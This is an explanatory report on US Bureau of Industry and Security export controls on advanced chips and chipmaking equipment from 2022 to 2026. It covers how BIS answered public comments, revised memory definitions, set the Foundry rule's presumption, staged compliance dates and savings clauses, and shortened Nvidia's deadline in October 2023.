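BIS did not adopt that test. Instead, for the controls on items subject to the EAR, it set a presumption of approval when the end user is headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country and is not majority-owned by a company from Macau or a D:5 country. The presumption also applies when a foreign product outside US jurisdiction performs the same function.

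The presumption for products with a foreign equivalent is close to what SIA had requested in case allied governments did not adopt similar controls. SIA had limited its request to civilian uses, but BIS's new policy does not include that condition. Exporters still have to apply and wait, and BIS may still refuse, but they can now argue that a denial would only shift the sale to a foreign competitor.

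### What BIS refused

Many commenters wanted BIS to secure allied agreement before imposing new controls. They cited ECRA, in which Congress expressed a preference for controls that several countries apply together. BIS replied that ECRA allows it to act first when national security requires. It was still seeking to have the controls adopted by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls. BIS had put the new tools in existing control-list entries partly because it expected the group to adopt the controls, but the group had not done so a year after the first rule.

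BIS also declined to publish a full list of restricted chip factories. It said it generally shared the industry's preference for naming companies on the Entity List and would add more over time. It pointed to the 28 organizations covered in the October 2022 rule, which it described as users of advanced computing items or supercomputers, and to 13 more it was adding that week, which it described as developers of AI models and AI chips. But an exporter could not tell from either group which factories in China made advanced chips. BIS warned that companies would still have to investigate customers that were not on the Entity List.

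Commenters also asked BIS to remove two low-level equipment codes, 3B991 and 3B992, from the control on making equipment. Items under these codes had generally needed no license for China before October 2022. BIS replied that exporters could still send such machines without a license to factories making older chips. The restriction applied to supplying Chinese companies that build the machines.

One commenter found it inconsistent that a finished machine could go to China without a license while parts for building the same machine there required one. BIS disagreed because it wanted to stop China from developing its own equipment industry, which would make the limits on advanced factories easier to evade. A finished American machine in an older factory does little for that industry, whereas American parts help Chinese firms build machines themselves. This reasoning explains why BIS was willing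 to release screws from the controls but not equipment for making older chips. BIS did ask commenters to identify machines used only for older chips, so the refusal was not necessarily permanent.

BIS also kept the 128-layer threshold for NAND memory. The commenter had argued that this memory was so widely available that selling equipment to Chinese NAND factories posed no security risk, and that the control would shift business to allied countries, where most NAND is produced. BIS answered that it had set the threshold to separate ordinary memory from the kind that raised concern. It gave no evidence about how easily buyers could obtain memory above the threshold.

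### Answers that did not change the text

Some commenters who asked BIS what the rule meant received unwelcome answers. SIA had asked how far back along a supply chain the license requirement runs. BIS replied that the requirement extends to the first export if the exporter knows the item will ultimately serve a prohibited use, even if other companies build it into new products abroad before then.

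In a related answer, BIS said that a supplier needs a license for all of its chipmaking goods if it knows that some will be used to make chips in China but doesn't know whether the factories are advanced. The supplier can exclude goods it can show will not be used to make chips in China or Macau. When another commenter said that many suppliers could not find out whether the factories were advanced, BIS acknowledged the difficulty but kept the requirement. It said the requirement would have less effect on Chinese companies that were open about their capabilities.

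Other answers were more reassuring. One commenter listed eight office activities and asked whether an American who performed them was "facilitating" a restricted shipment. BIS cleared five, including invoicing and human resources support, if administrative or clerical staff were only carrying out someone else's decision. Two more were acceptable because they concerned shipments that BIS had already authorized. Management oversight might need a license, depending on whether the manager took part in the decision to ship. SIA's nearly identical list included a ninth item, tax-related activities, which BIS did not address.

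In another reply to comments, BIS defined "facilitating" as making a shipment easier "by helping to bring about" the result. It did not add this definition to the EAR.

### More machines and more countries

While making these concessions, BIS added controls on several types of machine that etch, heat or clean wafers, and on more machines that deposit thin films. It also controlled equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very small circuits with light of very short wavelength. The etching controls partly reversed a 2015 decision, in which BIS removed a control on one kind of etching machine because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement also sold it. The new controls covered more precise machines, which BIS said were available only from member countries.

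BIS also extended the license requirement for listed machines, and the control on making equipment, from China and Macau to every country in Country Group D:5. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS updated public information page on export controls imposed on advanced computing* (2022), later revised to cover the 2023 rules, this added 21 countries, including Russia, Belarus and Venezuela.

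BIS also widened its authority over certain foreign-made lithography machines. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product with only a small share of controlled American content is normally outside the EAR. For one class of lithography machine, BIS reduced the permitted share to zero when the machine is destined for making advanced logic chips, so a single controlled American component brings the whole machine under the EAR. The zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has it on its own control list.

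BIS still predicted that the overall burden on exporters would fall, reasoning that the exclusions and narrower provisions outweighed the larger number of countries. It gave no calculation and did not mention the additional machines in its comparison.

### How much of the change came from the comments?

The comments' effect is clearest where BIS named a comment as its reason, as it did when it dropped the cobalt control and added electroless plating. BIS also credited commenters with finding an error outside the 63 topics. In October 2022 it had allowed companies to send replacement parts for advanced chips and computers to China without a license, but had left out the companion exception for sending foreign-made items there temporarily for testing and repair. BIS called this "an inadvertent oversight" and corrected it in the equipment rule.

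Seven of BIS's topics closely match requests or questions in SIA's filing. BIS accepted two of the requests, on masks and on public input to the annual report. It partly granted another through the temporary general license, refused the request for a list of factories, and answered the other three with explanations. The matches may not reflect SIA's influence alone, since companies often repeat points from their trade association's letter and other commenters may have submitted the same language.

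The comments were only part of the cause of other changes. BIS's answers to frequently asked questions had already settled much of the back-end problem, and the agency described part of the new rule as "codifying previously existing agency guidance". In its first set of answers, BIS had said, when discussing US persons, that it was considering revisions to the rule. Individual companies had been bringing their supply problems to BIS since October 2022, and BIS had dealt with some by authorization letter before it wrote the temporary general license.

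Allied controls also influenced the changes. Japan added advanced chipmaking equipment, including some lithography machines, to its control list on July 23, 2023, and BIS cited this in a footnote to the exception from the zero threshold. Commenters had asked for the exclusion for Americans at allied companies, and BIS justified it partly by saying that allied governments had, or might adopt, suitable controls. BIS had more reason to grant the exclusion once an ally had begun to restrict the same trade.

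## What became of the comments on the later rules?

BIS has answered only a few of the comments it received on the chip rules after October 2022. In April 2024 it clarified some of its earlier answers, and in December 2024 it postponed the remaining replies to a later rule. It does not appear to have published those replies, or a final rule closing any of the dockets.

Meanwhile, BIS kept revising the controls. Some revisions made changes commenters had asked for, and others withdrew concessions BIS had made in October 2023.

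### The April 2024 corrections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the April 2024 rule as correcting "inadvertent errors" in the two October 2023 rules and making additional clarifications. Many were drafting errors. For one kind of deposition machine, the October text gave a pressure of 13.33 kilopascals instead of 13.33 pascals. BIS had also left paragraph 4A090.b blank in the control-list entry for computers. In April, it added computers, assemblies and components containing chips that meet the limits in 3A090.b, the second of two classes of controlled chips.

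Another correction withdrew part of a concession. In October 2023 BIS had exempted masks and mask blanks from the control on helping China build chipmaking machines. In April 2024 it said it had unintentionally exempted the blanks for extreme ultraviolet masks too, and removed them from the exemption. BIS had also left these blanks out of the license requirement for advanced chipmaking equipment and the limits on US persons, and now added them to both.

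BIS also changed how it would review some applications. In October 2023, it adopted a presumption of approval where a foreign product outside US jurisdiction did the same job as the American one. The April text provides for case-by-case review of chipmaking equipment when equipment outside the license requirement performs the same function. BIS reasoned that refusing a license in such a case might not help national security. An exporter with a foreign competitor could still make that argument, but no longer had the presumption in its favor.

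The April rule also made clarifications that helped exporters use Notified Advanced Computing, a license exception created by the October 2023 chip rule. Under this exception, a company tells BIS about a planned sale of certain less powerful chips to China and may ship if BIS does not require a license. The April rule explained that BIS's online tracking system would show the result on the 25th day, that one notification could cover several shipments of the same item to the same customer, and that the company could estimate the quantity.

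### Answers to questions about answers

BIS also replied to comments in the April rule. It had received requests to clarify what it had written in October 2023 on four of the 63 topics in the equipment rule, so it reprinted the original questions with revised answers.

The most important revision concerned how far back along a supply chain the license requirement reaches. In October 2023, BIS said it reaches back to the first export if the exporter knows of the prohibited use. In April 2024, BIS gave different answers for chip factories and for makers of chipmaking machines.

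Suppose an American company ships a pump on the Commerce Control List to a manufacturer in Mexico, which will build it into a machine for an advanced chip factory in China. Under the revised answer, the control on advanced factories does not require a license for the pump merely because it will become part of a foreign-made machine. The manufacturer has to check separately whether its finished machine is subject to the EAR.

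The American company needs a license for the pump if it knows that the manufacturer will build it into a component on BIS's list of chipmaking equipment and that a Chinese company will use that component to make etching machines. Several commenters had asked about this case, pointing out that other parts of the same section mentioned incorporation and this one did not. BIS answered by adding a paragraph to the regulation that covers such indirect supply, because it wanted to stop support for a Chinese equipment industry.

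In the more lenient answer, BIS also warned that a manufacturer still needs a license if it restructures its supply chain to avoid the license requirement. SIA asked BIS to withdraw this kind of language because it could cover lawful business planning.

In its comment on the April rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) listed several pages of questions and requests from its earlier comments that BIS "has not yet addressed". It asked, for example, whether moving a machine elsewhere in the same country for repair or storage counts as a change of end use, which would require a new authorization. It also asked BIS to define "datacenter", a term that part of the chip control depends on. Because customers often order a few samples before a larger purchase, SIA asked whether the quantity an exporter must enter on a Notified Advanced Computing notification should be an estimate of six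 months of shipments or two years.

SIA understood that another round of corrections was on the way, but the next rule in the series came eight months later and consisted mainly of new controls.

### The replies BIS postponed

In the preamble to the December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was "still in the process of reviewing and responding to the comments" on the October 2023 rules and the April 2024 corrections. It said it would address them, together with comments on the new rule, "as needed in a subsequent rule", which left it room to answer only some of them.

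By then the comment period on the October 2023 rules had closed more than ten months earlier. BIS had taken about eight and a half months after comments closed on the October 2022 rule to publish its full written answers.

BIS did act on commenters' repeated request to name the factories in China that make advanced chips and the companies developing Chinese chipmaking equipment. It cited those comments when it published additions to the Entity List alongside the December rule. It gave 16 organizations a new label, Footnote 5, because they supported or might support China's production of advanced chips.

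The label also affected foreign suppliers. Under one of two new foreign direct product rules, foreign-made chipmaking equipment can require a license if a Footnote 5 organization is involved in the transaction. The rule covers equipment that is made with certain US technology, software or tools, or that contains a chip or other item made with such tools. BIS concluded that American tools are so common in chip factories that any machine containing a chip should raise a "red flag", a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping. The other new rule covers a narrower set of advanced machines but applies to Macau and every destination in Country Group D:5. Both rules have exclusions for suppliers in certain partner countries.

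Two other passages in the December rule addressed points that exporters had raised. BIS explained that if a company exports a machine to a warehouse and later installs it in the factory for which it was always intended, the second move is not a new transfer. This settles part of SIA's question about storage, though BIS did not mention SIA's comment and the explanation does not cover repair. BIS also simplified its new paragraph on indirect supply by removing one of its three conditions, after "several specific questions and concerns" about how the paragraph applied to intermediate products. The paragraph now applies if the item, in its original form or as part of something else, is for making listed equipment and the company making that equipment is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

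### Concessions that BIS took back

The October 2023 equipment rule had limited the control on making chipmaking machines to "front-end" equipment. BIS removed that limit in December 2024, saying that exporters would no longer have to work out whether a machine was front-end or back-end, and that Chinese companies would find it harder to obtain parts for one kind and use them for the other. Suppliers of parts for back-end machines that fall under one of the listed codes therefore lost an exemption they had held for about a year. As in October 2023, BIS invited companies to identify codes it could safely leave out.

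The other main concession, the exemption for EAR99 goods, remained in place. If the customer is on the Entity List, with or without a Footnote 5 designation, the license requirements for its entry also apply.

BIS also qualified its advice that each building counts as a separate facility. One of eight new red flags concerns an older chip factory physically connected to a building where a company makes advanced chips. If production can run across both buildings, BIS treats them as one facility unless the exporter can show that the destination building does not make advanced chips. BIS told exporters to resolve the doubt by asking for an advisory opinion.

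The largest additions had little to do with earlier comments. BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the control list as 3A090.c, with a threshold of more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter of the memory package. Every such memory stack then in production exceeded it. BIS explained that Chinese AI chips depended on imported memory of this kind. It added a license exception for less powerful stacks that a US or allied company sends to a packaging site and tracks until they return. Another new exception allowed certain factories on the Entity List to buy equipment for older chips with 45 days' notice to BIS, though only one organization was eligible at first.

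### A memory threshold that changed twice

BIS's reply to a comment on the definition of an advanced DRAM chip soon went out of date. In October 2023, BIS kept its limit of an "18 nanometer half-pitch" but adopted a formula from an industry roadmap after a commenter asked how to calculate it. In December 2024, it dropped half-pitch from the definition. Manufacturers could make much better memory without reducing the half-pitch, by packing memory cells more tightly or stacking them.

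| Rule | A DRAM chip is advanced if it has |
|---|---|
| October 2023 equipment rule | A half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less |
| December 2024 rule | A cell area below 0.0019 square micrometers, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter |
| Foundry rule, January 2025 | A cell area below 0.0026 square micrometers, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

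A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Through-silicon vias are vertical connections through the die, and manufacturers use them to stack memory.

BIS said in December that it did not intend to change the current effect of the controls. Its new cell-area limit was equivalent to the old half-pitch limit, since the roadmap formula converts a half-pitch of 18 nanometers into a cell area of about 0.0019 square micrometers.

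Six weeks later, in the Foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that the roadmap figures came from a theoretical model. The memory that factories actually produced at the 18-nanometer level had larger cells, so the December definition missed some of the chips BIS had meant to cover. The new cell area limit of 0.0026 square micrometers corresponds to a half-pitch of almost 21 nanometers under the old formula, with the same cell size factor of 6. BIS acknowledged that the change covered DRAM factories that the December definition had not.

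The formula that BIS had given the commenter therefore did not describe real memory chips well. BIS attributed this discovery to further analysis of production data and did not credit a comment. It wrote the amendment before the January 31 deadline for comments on the December rule.

In the Foundry rule, BIS also corrected a note in the December text that gave memory density in gigabytes, although the threshold was in gigabits, which are one-eighth the size. It fixed a code in a temporary general license and added controls on items that improve the resolution or alignment of certain lithography machines.

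It also widened the December controls in a way that is relevant to commenters' request for a list of names. BIS extended the rules written for Footnote 5 organizations to any facility that produces advanced logic or DRAM chips, whether or not BIS has listed it. A foreign supplier could therefore no longer rely on the Footnote 5 label alone, even for these rules.

### Chips that count as controlled until someone shows otherwise

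BIS presented the main part of the Foundry rule as an answer to commenters, writing that the rule "aims to address a common request from public comments" for more guidance on checking whether a chip exceeds the control thresholds. It did not say how many commenters made the request or what they proposed.

Factories have trouble checking a customer's claims about a chip because their contracts may forbid them to analyze the design file, and performance can be hard to judge from the file anyway. In October 2023 BIS told factories to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the control threshold. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another firm package it into a more powerful product.

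The Foundry rule replaced reliance on the customer's word with a presumption. It applies to logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or with a non-planar transistor design. When the factory or a packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that it falls under 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled class, and is designed or marketed for data centers. The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways.

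- **The designer is approved or authorized.** BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Until April 13, 2026, a designer headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5 could also count as authorized. It could not be located in Macau or a D:5 country or have a parent headquartered there, and it had to give the factory information for quarterly reports to BIS. Under the January 2025 text, a designer after that date must also have applied for approved status, and its authorization lasts only 180 days from the application.
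- **The factory packages the chip itself.** It must do so outside Macau and the D:5 countries and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The preamble gives no separate figure for 2028.
- **An approved packaging company attests to the count.** The same transistor limits apply. BIS initially approved 24 companies, including Amkor, Samsung and TSMC.

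BIS calculates the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into each square millimeter, so the factory does not need to see the design. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, for example, a 250-square-millimeter die counts as having 25 billion. A package with one such die is under the limit, but a package with two counts as having 50 billion, so the presumption stands unless the designer is approved or authorized.

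This gave factories the bright-line test many had wanted, but also added a new burden for them. An honest designer of an ordinary chip could need a license if the designer was not on the list, came from the wrong country and used a packaging company that BIS had not approved.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reduced the routes open to chip designers located in destinations where advanced AI chips require a license, according to the summary of its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Those destinations are the countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with exceptions for close partners, and five countries BIS added because of the risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS wanted more oversight of companies from these destinations that have their chips made in third countries.

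According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and the routes depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Since these designers cannot use the first route, the restriction must apply to the two that rely on transistor counts. A factory's attestation that a chip's transistor count is low enough may therefore no longer suffice if the designer comes from one of the affected countries. In its summary, BIS gives oversight as the reason for the change and does not mention the 15 comments on the Foundry rule.

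### Why there is still no final rule

BIS does not appear to have replaced any of the October 2023, April 2024, December 2024 or Foundry rules with a final rule. The November 2026 rule amends parts of the same regulations, but it is another interim final rule, with a new rulemaking number, and BIS is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027. Its summary does not mention the replies that BIS promised in December 2024.

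The spring 2025 edition of the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of rules in progress or recently completed, still listed the October 2022 and equipment rulemakings. The *Federal Register* record for the Foundry rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also refers to an entry in that edition. An entry does not commit an agency to a final rule, and one from spring 2025 is weak evidence of BIS's plans at the end of 2026.

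BIS could legally leave the comments unanswered because its rules are exempt from the usual notice-and-comment requirements. It had the same freedom in 2023 but still replied to comments on 63 topics in the equipment rule alone. BIS announced the delay in December 2024 without explaining it, so any account of the cause is an inference.

The best-supported explanation is that BIS changed the rules faster than it could work through the comments. It added controls in December 2024 while still reading comments on the previous ones, then amended the new controls before comments on them were due. By January 2025, a detailed reply about half-pitch would have concerned a definition that no longer existed. This suggests that BIS preferred to work on the next rule. But that would not explain its handling of questions that stayed relevant throughout, such as the meaning of "headquartered".

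The change of administration may explain why BIS did not answer comments after January 2025. BIS published the Foundry rule four days before President Trump took office, and the comment periods for it and the December rule closed in March, under officials who had written neither rule. In May BIS announced that it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule, without settling on a replacement. These dates suggest an interruption, but they do not show that the new officials decided against answering comments. The change also cannot explain why comments due in January 2024 were still unanswered that December.

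There is less evidence that BIS was short of staff. The two October 2023 rules received 64 recorded comments, about 30% more than the 49 on the October 2022 rule. The increase may have slowed BIS down, but it does not show a staff shortage. A few specialists may also have handled the comments. BIS named the same official as the contact for technical questions about chips and chipmaking equipment in the April 2024, December 2024 and January 2025 rules, but that does not establish who reviewed the comments or how much time they had.

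## How did compliance dates and savings clauses soften the rules?

BIS gave exporters between two weeks and a month to comply with most of its main chip controls. But the October 2022 equipment controls applied on the day BIS released them, and the AI Diffusion Rule allowed about four months. BIS allowed this time by either delaying the effective date or setting a later compliance date. At least three rules also had a savings clause for goods already at the dock or on their way there.

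These savings clauses did not protect a company that had only signed a contract, and not every company could count on the full delay. In October 2023 the US government told Nvidia that the new license requirement already applied to its most powerful chips, 25 days before the rule's effective date.

| Rule and provisions | Made public | Effective | Compliance required from | Days of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
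| October 2022: chipmaking equipment | October 7, 2022 | October 7, 2022 | October 7, 2022 | 0 |
| October 2022: US persons | October 7, 2022 | October 12, 2022 | October 12, 2022 | 5 |
| October 2022: chips, supercomputers, foreign direct product rules | October 7, 2022 | October 21, 2022 | October 21, 2022 | 14 |
| Macau extension | By January 18, 2023 | January 17, 2023 | January 17, 2023 | Little or none |
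| October 2023 chip and equipment rules | October 17, 2023 | November 17, 2023 | November 17, 2023 | 31 |
| April 2024 corrections | March 29, 2024 | April 4, 2024 | April 4, 2024 | 6 |
| December 2024: red flags, software keys | December 2, 2024 | December 2, 2024 | December 2, 2024 | 0 |
| December 2024: memory, equipment, foreign direct product rules | December 2, 2024 | December 2, 2024 | December 31, 2024 | 29 |
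| AI Diffusion Rule: most provisions | January 13, 2025 | January 13, 2025 | May 15, 2025 | 122 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: three security paragraphs | January 13, 2025 | January 13, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | 367 |
| Foundry rule: new requirements | January 15, 2025 | January 16, 2025 | January 31, 2025 | 16 |

The last column counts from the day BIS made the text public to the first day on which exporters had to comply.

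### Staged effective dates

A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ends with numbered instructions that each change one part of the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can give each instruction its own effective date. In the October 2022 rule, five instructions took effect on October 7, one on October 12 and twelve on October 21. The rule amended four parts of the regulations twice. For example, it changed the Commerce Control List on October 7 to add chipmaking equipment and again on October 21 to add advanced chips.

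The new entry for advanced chips did not take effect until October 21. On October 20, a company could still ship such a chip to an ordinary customer in China without a license if no other control applied, even though BIS had announced the new control two weeks earlier. The control on the newly listed machines had no such delay.

BIS said it was controlling the equipment at once to address immediate concerns about China's intentions. It did not say why the chip controls could wait. One possible reason is that these controls relied on new foreign direct product rules, which companies outside the United States had to learn to apply. To help, BIS provided a model certificate that a supplier could sign to tell the next company in the chain whether a product was subject to the EAR under the new rule for advanced chips.

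Some commenters thought the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had moved too fast. One said that a delayed start would have let companies study the rule and set up compliance programs. Another, who had dealt with BIS shortly after publication, said the agency did not seem ready to advise the public on the rule. In the October 2023 chip rule, BIS agreed that longer delays can reduce confusion and improve compliance, but it rejected a six-month delay because of the risk of stockpiling. It also defended its preparations, citing an hour-long public briefing on the day of publication, its published answers to questions, and internal training for staff who dealt with the public.

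BIS then delayed both October 2023 rules by about a month. This was easy for exporters to follow, because the old text continued to govern nearly everything until November 17. But the delay also postponed the concessions. A company supplying EAR99 screws to a Chinese toolmaker, for example, still needed a license for another month, and chip exporters could not use the Notified Advanced Computing exception until November 17.

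BIS can also use a staged date to remove a provision. One instruction in the October 2023 equipment rule took effect on January 1, 2026, more than two years after the rest. It deleted the paragraph containing a temporary general license that had expired the day before.

### Compliance dates

In its last three rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the regulations almost immediately but gave exporters more time to comply with many of the requirements. Companies could therefore use new permissions before they had to obey new restrictions. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) explains that BIS made the AI Diffusion Rule's license exceptions and authorizations available at once so that companies able to move quickly could use them.

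In the December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a compliance date of December 31 for twelve numbered instructions. They covered:

- the control on high-bandwidth memory, with related software and technology;
- the new and revised entries for chipmaking equipment, with related software and technology;
- the new foreign direct product rules and the provisions for Footnote 5 organizations;
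- the new definition of an advanced DRAM chip.

Everything else applied from December 2, including the eight new red flags and a provision on software keys, the codes that unlock software or hardware. BIS specified that a key falls under the same controls as the software it unlocks, or under the matching software entry if it unlocks hardware.

Compliance was immediate by default, so to learn whether a change was delayed, an exporter had to find the instruction that made it and check whether BIS had listed that instruction's number. The dates also meant that, for a few weeks, foreign toolmakers were supposed to watch for warning signs that a machine might fall under the new foreign direct product rules, although they did not yet have to comply with those rules.

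BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, and gave exporters 120 days, until May 15, to comply with most provisions. It allowed 365 days, until January 15, 2026, for three security paragraphs in the requirements for data centers seeking advance approval to receive chips. Neither deadline mattered in practice because BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025.

The delay would not have applied to the national quotas BIS had set for the total computing power of the advanced chips it would license to many countries. BIS announced that it would count exports against those quotas from January 1, 2025, twelve days before the rule took effect.

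The Foundry rule took effect on January 16, 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies until January 31 to comply with the new requirements. BIS stressed that the extra time applied only to text the rule had changed. A factory that knew it was making a controlled chip for a customer in China still needed a license on January 20. The delay covered the new presumption that certain chips are controlled until someone shows otherwise. Until January 31, a factory could still rely on a customer's assurance that a chip fell below the threshold, as long as the factory had resolved any red flags.

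Two compliance dates a month apart made the changing definition of an advanced DRAM chip harder to follow. Exporters could use the old half-pitch test through December 30, but they had to apply the December definition from December 31 and the wider Foundry definition from January 31. A company that needed several weeks to check which of its customers' factories met the December definition might have had to repeat the check under the Foundry definition as soon as it finished.

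The Foundry rule's presumption worked together with the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, but exporters did not have to comply with that requirement until May 15. From January 31 until then, the two rules seem, on their face, to have required a license for a chip presumed to be controlled only if it was going to a destination that older controls already covered.

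### Savings clauses

The savings clause in the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule covered goods that on October 7 were on the dock for loading, on a lighter (a small boat that carries cargo out to a ship), aboard an exporting carrier, or on their way to a port of export. These goods could continue to their destination under the old rules if the company exported them by the deadline. Goods count as exported when they leave the United States, so a ship that sailed on November 3 could still arrive in Shanghai later that month.

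| Rule | Cut-off date | Goods covered | Export deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | October 7, 2022 | On the dock, on a lighter, aboard a carrier or on the way to a port | November 7, 2022 |
| Macau extension | January 17, 2023 | On the dock, aboard a carrier or on the way to a port | February 16, 2023 |
| October 2023 chip and equipment rules | No clause apparent | – | – |
| April 2024 corrections | April 4, 2024 | Same places as in October 2022, if shipped to fill an actual order | Not found |
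| December 2024 rule | Not found | – | – |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Not found | – | – |
| Foundry rule | Not found | – | – |

The deadline in the October 2022 savings clause was not quite clear. One sentence requires export "before November 7, 2022", while the next requires a license for goods that had not left before midnight "on November 7", so a careful exporter would have shipped by November 6.

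The cut-off date was a bigger problem because BIS used October 7 for the whole rule, although the chip controls did not begin until October 21. A crate of chips that reached the dock on October 19 and left on October 22 fell outside the clause as written, because it left after the controls began but had not been at the dock or on its way there on October 7. The clause helped a chip exporter only if the goods had set off for the dock by October 7 and still had not left it two weeks later. It was much more useful for exporters of chipmaking machines, because the controls on those machines began on October 7.

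The April 2024 clause added a requirement that the goods be in transit "pursuant to actual orders", according to *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. A company therefore could not protect unsold stock by rushing it to the port and finding a buyer later.

The October 2023 rules appear to have had no savings clause. In the 2022 rule, the clause comes just before the statement of BIS's legal authority, and neither 2023 rule has one there. Instead, exporters had a month to ship before the rules took effect on November 17. A container still in port on that date needed a license if the new controls covered its contents.

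### Contracts, licenses and repairs

All three known savings clauses depended on where the goods were. A company that had signed a contract, taken a deposit and built the product was not protected until the product was on its way to the port. If it had shipped half an order, the clause did not cover the half still in the factory.

In its October 2023 equipment rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would consider "contract sanctity", the principle that new controls should respect existing agreements, when reviewing license applications for the newly listed machines. An existing contract could strengthen an application, but the seller still had to apply, and BIS could refuse.

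An existing license with a year left gave its holder far more time than any of the savings clauses. In its January 2023 answers to questions about the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that licenses it had already issued for newly controlled items would remain valid until they expired, unless it suspended or revoked them or added conditions. It took the same approach in October 2023, when it abolished the equipment code 3B090. Companies could keep using licenses issued under that code but had to put the new code on their export paperwork.

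Under the EAR, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both people are in the same American office. But BIS did not require a license for technology that someone had lawfully received before the new controls, reasoning that people keep what they know. The company still needed a new authorization before sharing different controlled technology with that person, even if it fell under the same classification code.

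The savings clauses did not cover later servicing, but in October 2022 BIS made two license exceptions available for servicing chips and computers, one for repairs and replacement parts and one for software updates. Both required that the original product had reached its location lawfully and was still in legal use. Neither could be used for a supercomputer in China.

Makers of chipmaking machines were worse off. BIS allowed only one license exception for the newly listed machines, for US government use, and the control on advanced chip factories covered spare parts as well as machines. An American toolmaker that had lawfully delivered a machine to such a factory in September 2022 would have needed a license to send a spare part for it in November.

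The savings clause covered shipments but not work, so from October 12, 2022, an American engineer needed a license to finish a repair already under way at an advanced Chinese factory if the machine was foreign-made and not subject to the EAR.

### One order at three stages

Suppose a California company has agreed to sell 500 AI accelerator cards to a cloud-computing firm in Shanghai. The buyer is not on the Entity List or building a supercomputer. The cards needed no license before, but the new rule controls them. When the control takes effect, the order may be at any of three stages.

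| Stage of the order | October 2022 rule: control begins October 21 | October 2023 chip rule: control begins November 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract signed, cards in the warehouse | License needed | License needed |
| Cards loaded on a ship still in port | No license needed if the cards were at the dock, aboard or on the way there on October 7 and leave by the November deadline; otherwise a license is needed | License needed, since the rule appears to have no savings clause |
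| Cards delivered, some waiting for replacement parts | No license needed for the parts if they qualify for the repair exception | Same |

If the ship left the United States before the control began, the company needs no license under either rule, because the export has already happened. The repair exception in the last row covers parts for cards the buyer already has. If the company has delivered 300 cards and still owes 200, it needs a license for those 200 because they are a new shipment.

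A compliance date gives a simpler result. If the order had been for high-bandwidth memory under the December 2024 rule, the company could have gone ahead at all three stages on December 2, the effective date, as long as no older control applied. Any memory still in the warehouse on December 31, the compliance date, would have needed a license.

In this example, the seller's best protection is to ship quickly. Under the October 2023 rule, it had from October 17 to November 16 to export the cards. Nvidia was apparently trying to do much the same when the government intervened.

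### Nvidia's shortened deadline

On October 17, 2023, the day BIS released the chip rule, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new license requirements would cover at least seven of its products: the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, and both fell below the limits BIS had set in 2022. Fortune (2023), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that Nvidia had already filled its orders for that year and was pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the rule took effect in mid-November.

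On October 23, the government told Nvidia that the requirement already applied to some of these chips. Nvidia disclosed this the next morning in its *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing with the US securities regulator. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported that the notice covered products that were designed or marketed for data centers and had a "total processing performance" (BIS's measure of a chip's computing power) of 4800 or more. The A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S met both conditions. Nvidia did not name the L40 or the RTX 4090, a gaming card, among the products affected.

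Nvidia had six days between the release of the rule and the notice, instead of the month BIS had announced. The requirement applied to the five chips two days before the *Federal Register* published the rule. For sales to China, the earlier date mattered most for the A800, H800 and L40S, because the A100 and H100 already needed a license under the 2022 rule. For those two chips, it mattered mainly in the countries the 2023 rule added, such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

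BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company without publishing a rule, through what exporters call an is-informed letter. The October 2022 controls on supercomputers and chip factories include one such power. Under that provision, a senior BIS official may authorize a notice to a particular company, and the notice may be oral if BIS follows it in writing within two working days. The government may have used a power of this kind with Nvidia, but accounts of the filing do not identify the legal basis or specify whether the notice came by letter. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* quotes Nvidia as writing only that the government "informed" it.

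The accounts do not give the government's reason either. Presumably it wanted to stop a rush of deliveries before November 17. Nvidia's customers in China had already placed their orders for 2024, but those orders gave Nvidia no right to ship. On November 1, Nvidia's shares fell about 2.5% after a report that the rules put $5 billion of its Chinese orders at risk, then recovered.

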